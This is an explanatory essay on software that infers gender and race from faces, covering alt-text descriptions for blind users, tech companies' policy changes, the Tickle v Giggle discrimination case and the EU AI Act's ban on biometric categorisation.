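Katzman and colleagues suggest that whether to remove tags depends partly on who will use them. A social media company might delete some tags to avoid demeaning people, while developers of a tool for blind users might decide that erasing groups is worse than sometimes applying the wrong tag.

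### Image descriptions for blind users

Blind people often use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. For a picture, the program reads a written description called alt text. Facebook generates many of these descriptions automatically. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and Levy, 2021) compares the company's policies on mentioning race, gender and age with the practice of museums, where people write the descriptions. It also considers two strategies that seem to avoid the ethical problem and finds that neither easily resolves it.

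The argument for including race and gender in image descriptions is that sighted users can already see what people look like. The deafblind lawyer Haben Girma has said that other blind people often assume she is white, and she urges people who describe pictures to mention race. Her experience shows that when a description leaves race out, readers may assume the person belongs to the group they think of as normal. Descriptions that mention race only for people who aren't white strengthen that assumption.

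Sighted users see a person's appearance, not their identity, so equal access for screen-reader users is a stronger argument for describing what is visible than for using the label "woman". In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed screen-reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so had reason to care about both what descriptions tell them and how they represent people like them. The paper discusses when race, gender and disability are relevant to a picture, and warns that descriptions could amplify the biases of both people and software.

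A simple calculation shows what a developer has to weigh. Let *p* be the probability that a label is right, *b* the benefit of a correct label and *c* the harm of a wrong one. Labelling does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong label does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the software must be right more than 90 per cent of the time for labelling to do more good than harm. The commercial classifiers in the 2019 audit met this standard on average for pictures tagged #woman and #man, but not for those of trans people, and they were never right about non-binary people. A developer who looked only at the average would keep the labels. In this calculation, a benefit to the reader can also offset a harm to the person in the picture, who may gain nothing from the description.

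Describing features such as short hair avoids a direct claim about identity, but readers associate many such descriptions with one gender. Where possible, it is better for people to describe themselves. Someone who posts a selfie can write "a Black woman in a red coat" without anyone having to guess. This doesn't work for pictures of strangers or old photographs, and many people who post pictures won't write a description. For those pictures, a developer still has to choose between guessing gender and race and leaving them out.

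### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon changed

In February 2020 Google told customers that its Cloud Vision image tagger would stop labelling people "man" or "woman" and use "person" instead. It said that a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance. This overstates the case, since appearance is good evidence of most people's gender, though never conclusive.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw features of its face software that inferred gender, age, emotion and other attributes. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had another year. But Microsoft said it would keep using these capabilities in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Katzman and colleagues later drew much the same distinction between uses.

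Amazon kept its gender classifier and published advice on using it. According to its developer guide, the "male" or "female" prediction is based on how a face looks in a particular picture and doesn't indicate gender identity. The guide gives the example of a male actor, whom the software might label "female" if he wears a long-haired wig and earrings for a role. Amazon advises customers not to use the predictions for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services, and recommends using them for statistics about large groups.

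The distinction between individuals and statistics is sound to a degree. Let *s* be the true share of women in a group of men and women, and let *t*F and *t*M be the true positive rates for women and men. The share that the software reports is

*s* × *t*F + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *t*M)

Suppose software correctly classifies 96 per cent of women and 98 per cent of men. If 30 per cent of a website's 10,000 users are women, the software's estimate is 30.2 per cent. It mislabels 260 people, but the errors in the two directions nearly cancel out. But if only 5 per cent of the users are women, the estimate is 6.7 per cent, which overstates their number by a third. Neither estimate identifies non-binary people.

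Withdrawing labels from one product doesn't stop a company's other products from producing them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, labels people in photographs by gender when a user asks. Withdrawal still makes a difference because customers must now ask for a gender label instead of receiving one with every result.

### A discount from a ticket machine

On 18 March 2019, Equal Pay Day in Germany, Berlin's public transport company offered women a 21 per cent discount, matching the gap between men's and women's average hourly pay. The campaign included a ticket machine that scanned customers' faces and gave the discount to those it classified as women.

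The campaign protested against unequal pay, which results from how employers and society treat women, but the machine gave the discount to people whom a program classified as women by their appearance. A woman who was refused it would have had to dispute the result in public or pay the full price. Although the protest lasted only one day, little money was at stake, and a scan is quicker than checking documents, a button marked "I am a woman" would have worked as well. Some men would have lied, but each would have saved only about a fifth of the fare.

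### Tickle v Giggle

Roxanne Tickle took the company behind the women-only app Giggle to court over her exclusion from the app. The Federal Court of Australia's 2026 appeal judgment describes how the app checked applicants. Giggle used face software from the US company Kairos, at a setting with a stated accuracy of 94 per cent. Applicants whom the software rejected saw a message asking them to try again and could upload another selfie, but the company was not notified. Its reviewers looked at the accepted selfies and blocked a substantial number of those users. They could find men whom the software had let in, but they learned of women it had turned away only if those women complained.

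Tickle joined in February 2021 and found several months later that she could no longer post or read comments. When she emailed in October, the founder, Sally Grover, apologised for the trouble and asked for her phone number. Grover then looked at the selfie, told her father that a man had called her, and stopped responding.

In 2024, the trial judge found indirect discrimination, which means imposing a condition that disadvantages a group, and awarded Tickle 10,000 Australian dollars. In May 2026, three appeal judges instead found that excluding her and refusing to readmit her were each direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. They raised the award to 20,000 dollars.

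Giggle argued that it had excluded everyone who looked male, whatever their gender identity, and that Grover hadn't known Tickle was transgender. Its lawyers objected that the case against it relied on a false assumption that people with the same gender identity look alike. Tickle replied that if the law required knowledge, people who deny that trans women are women could never break it.

Justice Perry agreed with Tickle. The statute protects people from worse treatment based on characteristics, including appearance, that people of their gender identity generally have or that others generally attribute to them. Perry reasoned that people usually judge someone's gender by impression, so requiring proof of what they knew would defeat the law's purpose.

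The result also depended on whom the judges compared Tickle with. Giggle proposed a man who isn't transgender. It would have blocked him too, so by that comparison Tickle was treated no worse. Perry instead chose a woman who isn't transgender, whom Giggle would have admitted. She reasoned that comparing a trans woman with a man would repeat the treatment the law was meant to stop. Someone who shares Grover's view of sex can fairly object, on philosophical grounds, that this assumes the point in dispute. But the judges had to apply a statute meant to protect people from being treated according to their sex at birth rather than their gender identity.

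Giggle's broader defence was that women need their own spaces. At the trial, its supporters argued that these protect women from assault and harassment, give them privacy, and help them organise. Australian law permits "special measures" to achieve equality between men and women. The judges held that this exception can be a defence to a complaint of sex discrimination but not of gender identity discrimination. Law and Religion Australia criticises this reading and points out that the appeal judges accepted it wasn't the most natural one.

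The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, finding no reason to doubt the judges' interpretation of the exception. According to Law and Religion Australia, such a refusal does not create a binding precedent or settle what "sex" means in the statute.

The courts did not decide whether gender is natural. In its 2024 trial judgment, the Federal Court of Australia said the debate about whether womanhood is a natural or a social category was "well outside" what it had to determine. On appeal, Perry found it unnecessary to decide whether "sex" in the statute means sex at birth. The other two judges wrote that the statute doesn't treat sex as binary, and that sex, in the ordinary meaning of the word, is not immutable. These conclusions don't settle premise 1, because they are about a law and the meaning of a word.

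One step in Perry's own reasoning relies on the belief that groups look a certain way. She held that the physical features Grover took for male belong "generally to transgender women". The other part of the test covers characteristics that others attribute to a group, so it requires only that people believe trans women look like this. Perry found that Tickle's case met one part or the other, but did not decide which.

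The judges did not have to decide whether a rejection by software would be unlawful, because the software had accepted Tickle. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter* therefore treats the human reviewer as part of the problem. A company probably couldn't defend an automated rejection by arguing that software has no intentions, since Perry held that direct discrimination requires no discriminatory motive. But Perry also relied on Giggle's policy of excluding trans women. If an app welcomed trans women but its software often rejected them, it might instead face a claim of indirect discrimination, which it could defeat by proving that the check was reasonable.

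A different legal definition of "woman" would not make the software more suitable. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "woman" in Britain's Equality Act refers to biological sex. The ruling gives women's services a stronger case for excluding trans women, but a face classifier would still admit some trans women and reject some of the women the service is for.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act goes further than discrimination law by banning some classifiers without requiring proof that they caused harm. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited companies and public bodies from selling or using systems that categorise individual people from biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses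 that the ban applies only if a system meets all of its conditions. Gender is not on the list, so a gender classifier falls outside the ban even if it categorises every passer-by individually from their face.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding on courts, give examples of where the boundary lies:

| System | Banned? | Reason |
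|---|---|---|
| Infers a person's race from their voice | Yes | Race is a listed trait |
| Infers religion from faces or tattoos | Yes | Religious belief is a listed trait |
| Infers sexual orientation from social media photos to target advertisements | Yes | The service doesn't technically need the inference |
| Sorts people by skin or eye colour | No | Colour is not treated as race |
| Sorts people by headscarves or crosses they wear | No | Clothes and accessories are not biometric data |
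| Analyses a shopper's face to show how a product would look on them | No | The feature is inseparable from the sale |
| Labels a lawfully acquired set of face pictures to balance ethnic groups | No | Labelling datasets is exempt |

Distinguishing skin colour from race is reasonable in principle, since people of the same race vary in colour, but a shop could use a skin-colour classifier to single out many of the same customers as a race classifier would. The shop might still break discrimination law, but a customer would have to show that the shop had treated her worse.

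The exemption for datasets protects fairness tests that need labels. The European Commission says the Act may even require this labelling, so that developers don't train a system on data biased against a group. The same sentence of the Act also exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In its guidelines, the Commission treats this as part of the exemption for labelling and filtering datasets. A police force that read the words more broadly might claim permission to sort people by race as they pass a camera. That would allow in Europe something close to the software China has used to look for Uyghurs.

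The Act also regulates some systems that it does not ban. It classes biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, which probably includes gender classifiers because EU law protects people from sex discrimination. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Organisations that use biometric categorisation must generally tell the people exposed to it. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Giggle's experience suggests that human oversight alone is a weak safeguard, because a reviewer may judge appearance more strictly than the software does.

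### Privacy, discrimination or reification

The European Commission gives several reasons for the ban. One is privacy, because software can extract sensitive information from a face without the person's knowledge. Another is discrimination, for example if a business refuses someone a service because it thinks they are of a certain race. The guidelines also describe assigning people to groups by race or by sexual or political orientation as a violation of human dignity.

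The appeal to dignity comes closest to the charge of reification because it is an objection to the assignment itself, not only to its consequences. But a law against reification would be unlikely to leave out gender, the category that classifiers most often assign. Exempting ethnic labels in datasets would also be hard to justify, because they can reify a group even when developers use them to prevent discrimination. The phrase "deduce or infer their race" suggests that each person has a race for software to discover. The EU's data protection law is more careful and states that using the term "racial origin" doesn't imply acceptance of theories that separate human races exist.

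The ban's legal basis doesn't show its purpose either. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the rules on police use of biometric categorisation are based on the EU's power over data protection, while the rest of the ban is based on its power to regulate the internal market. But a market rule can also serve privacy or equality.

The list of traits is better evidence that the ban was modelled on privacy law. It closely resembles the list of specially protected information in European data protection law, which includes race, beliefs, union membership and sexual orientation but not gender. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities recommended prohibiting biometric categorisation by gender as well, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted for a wider ban that included it.

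One argument for the narrower list is that most people show their gender openly, whereas many keep their politics or sexual orientation private. Participants in Engelmann's survey also accepted inferences about gender for advertising. These are good reasons to treat a billboard's guess about gender as less intrusive for most people, but they are weaker for trans people. A wrong label may humiliate a trans person, and a stored label that contradicts her documents may reveal her gender history.
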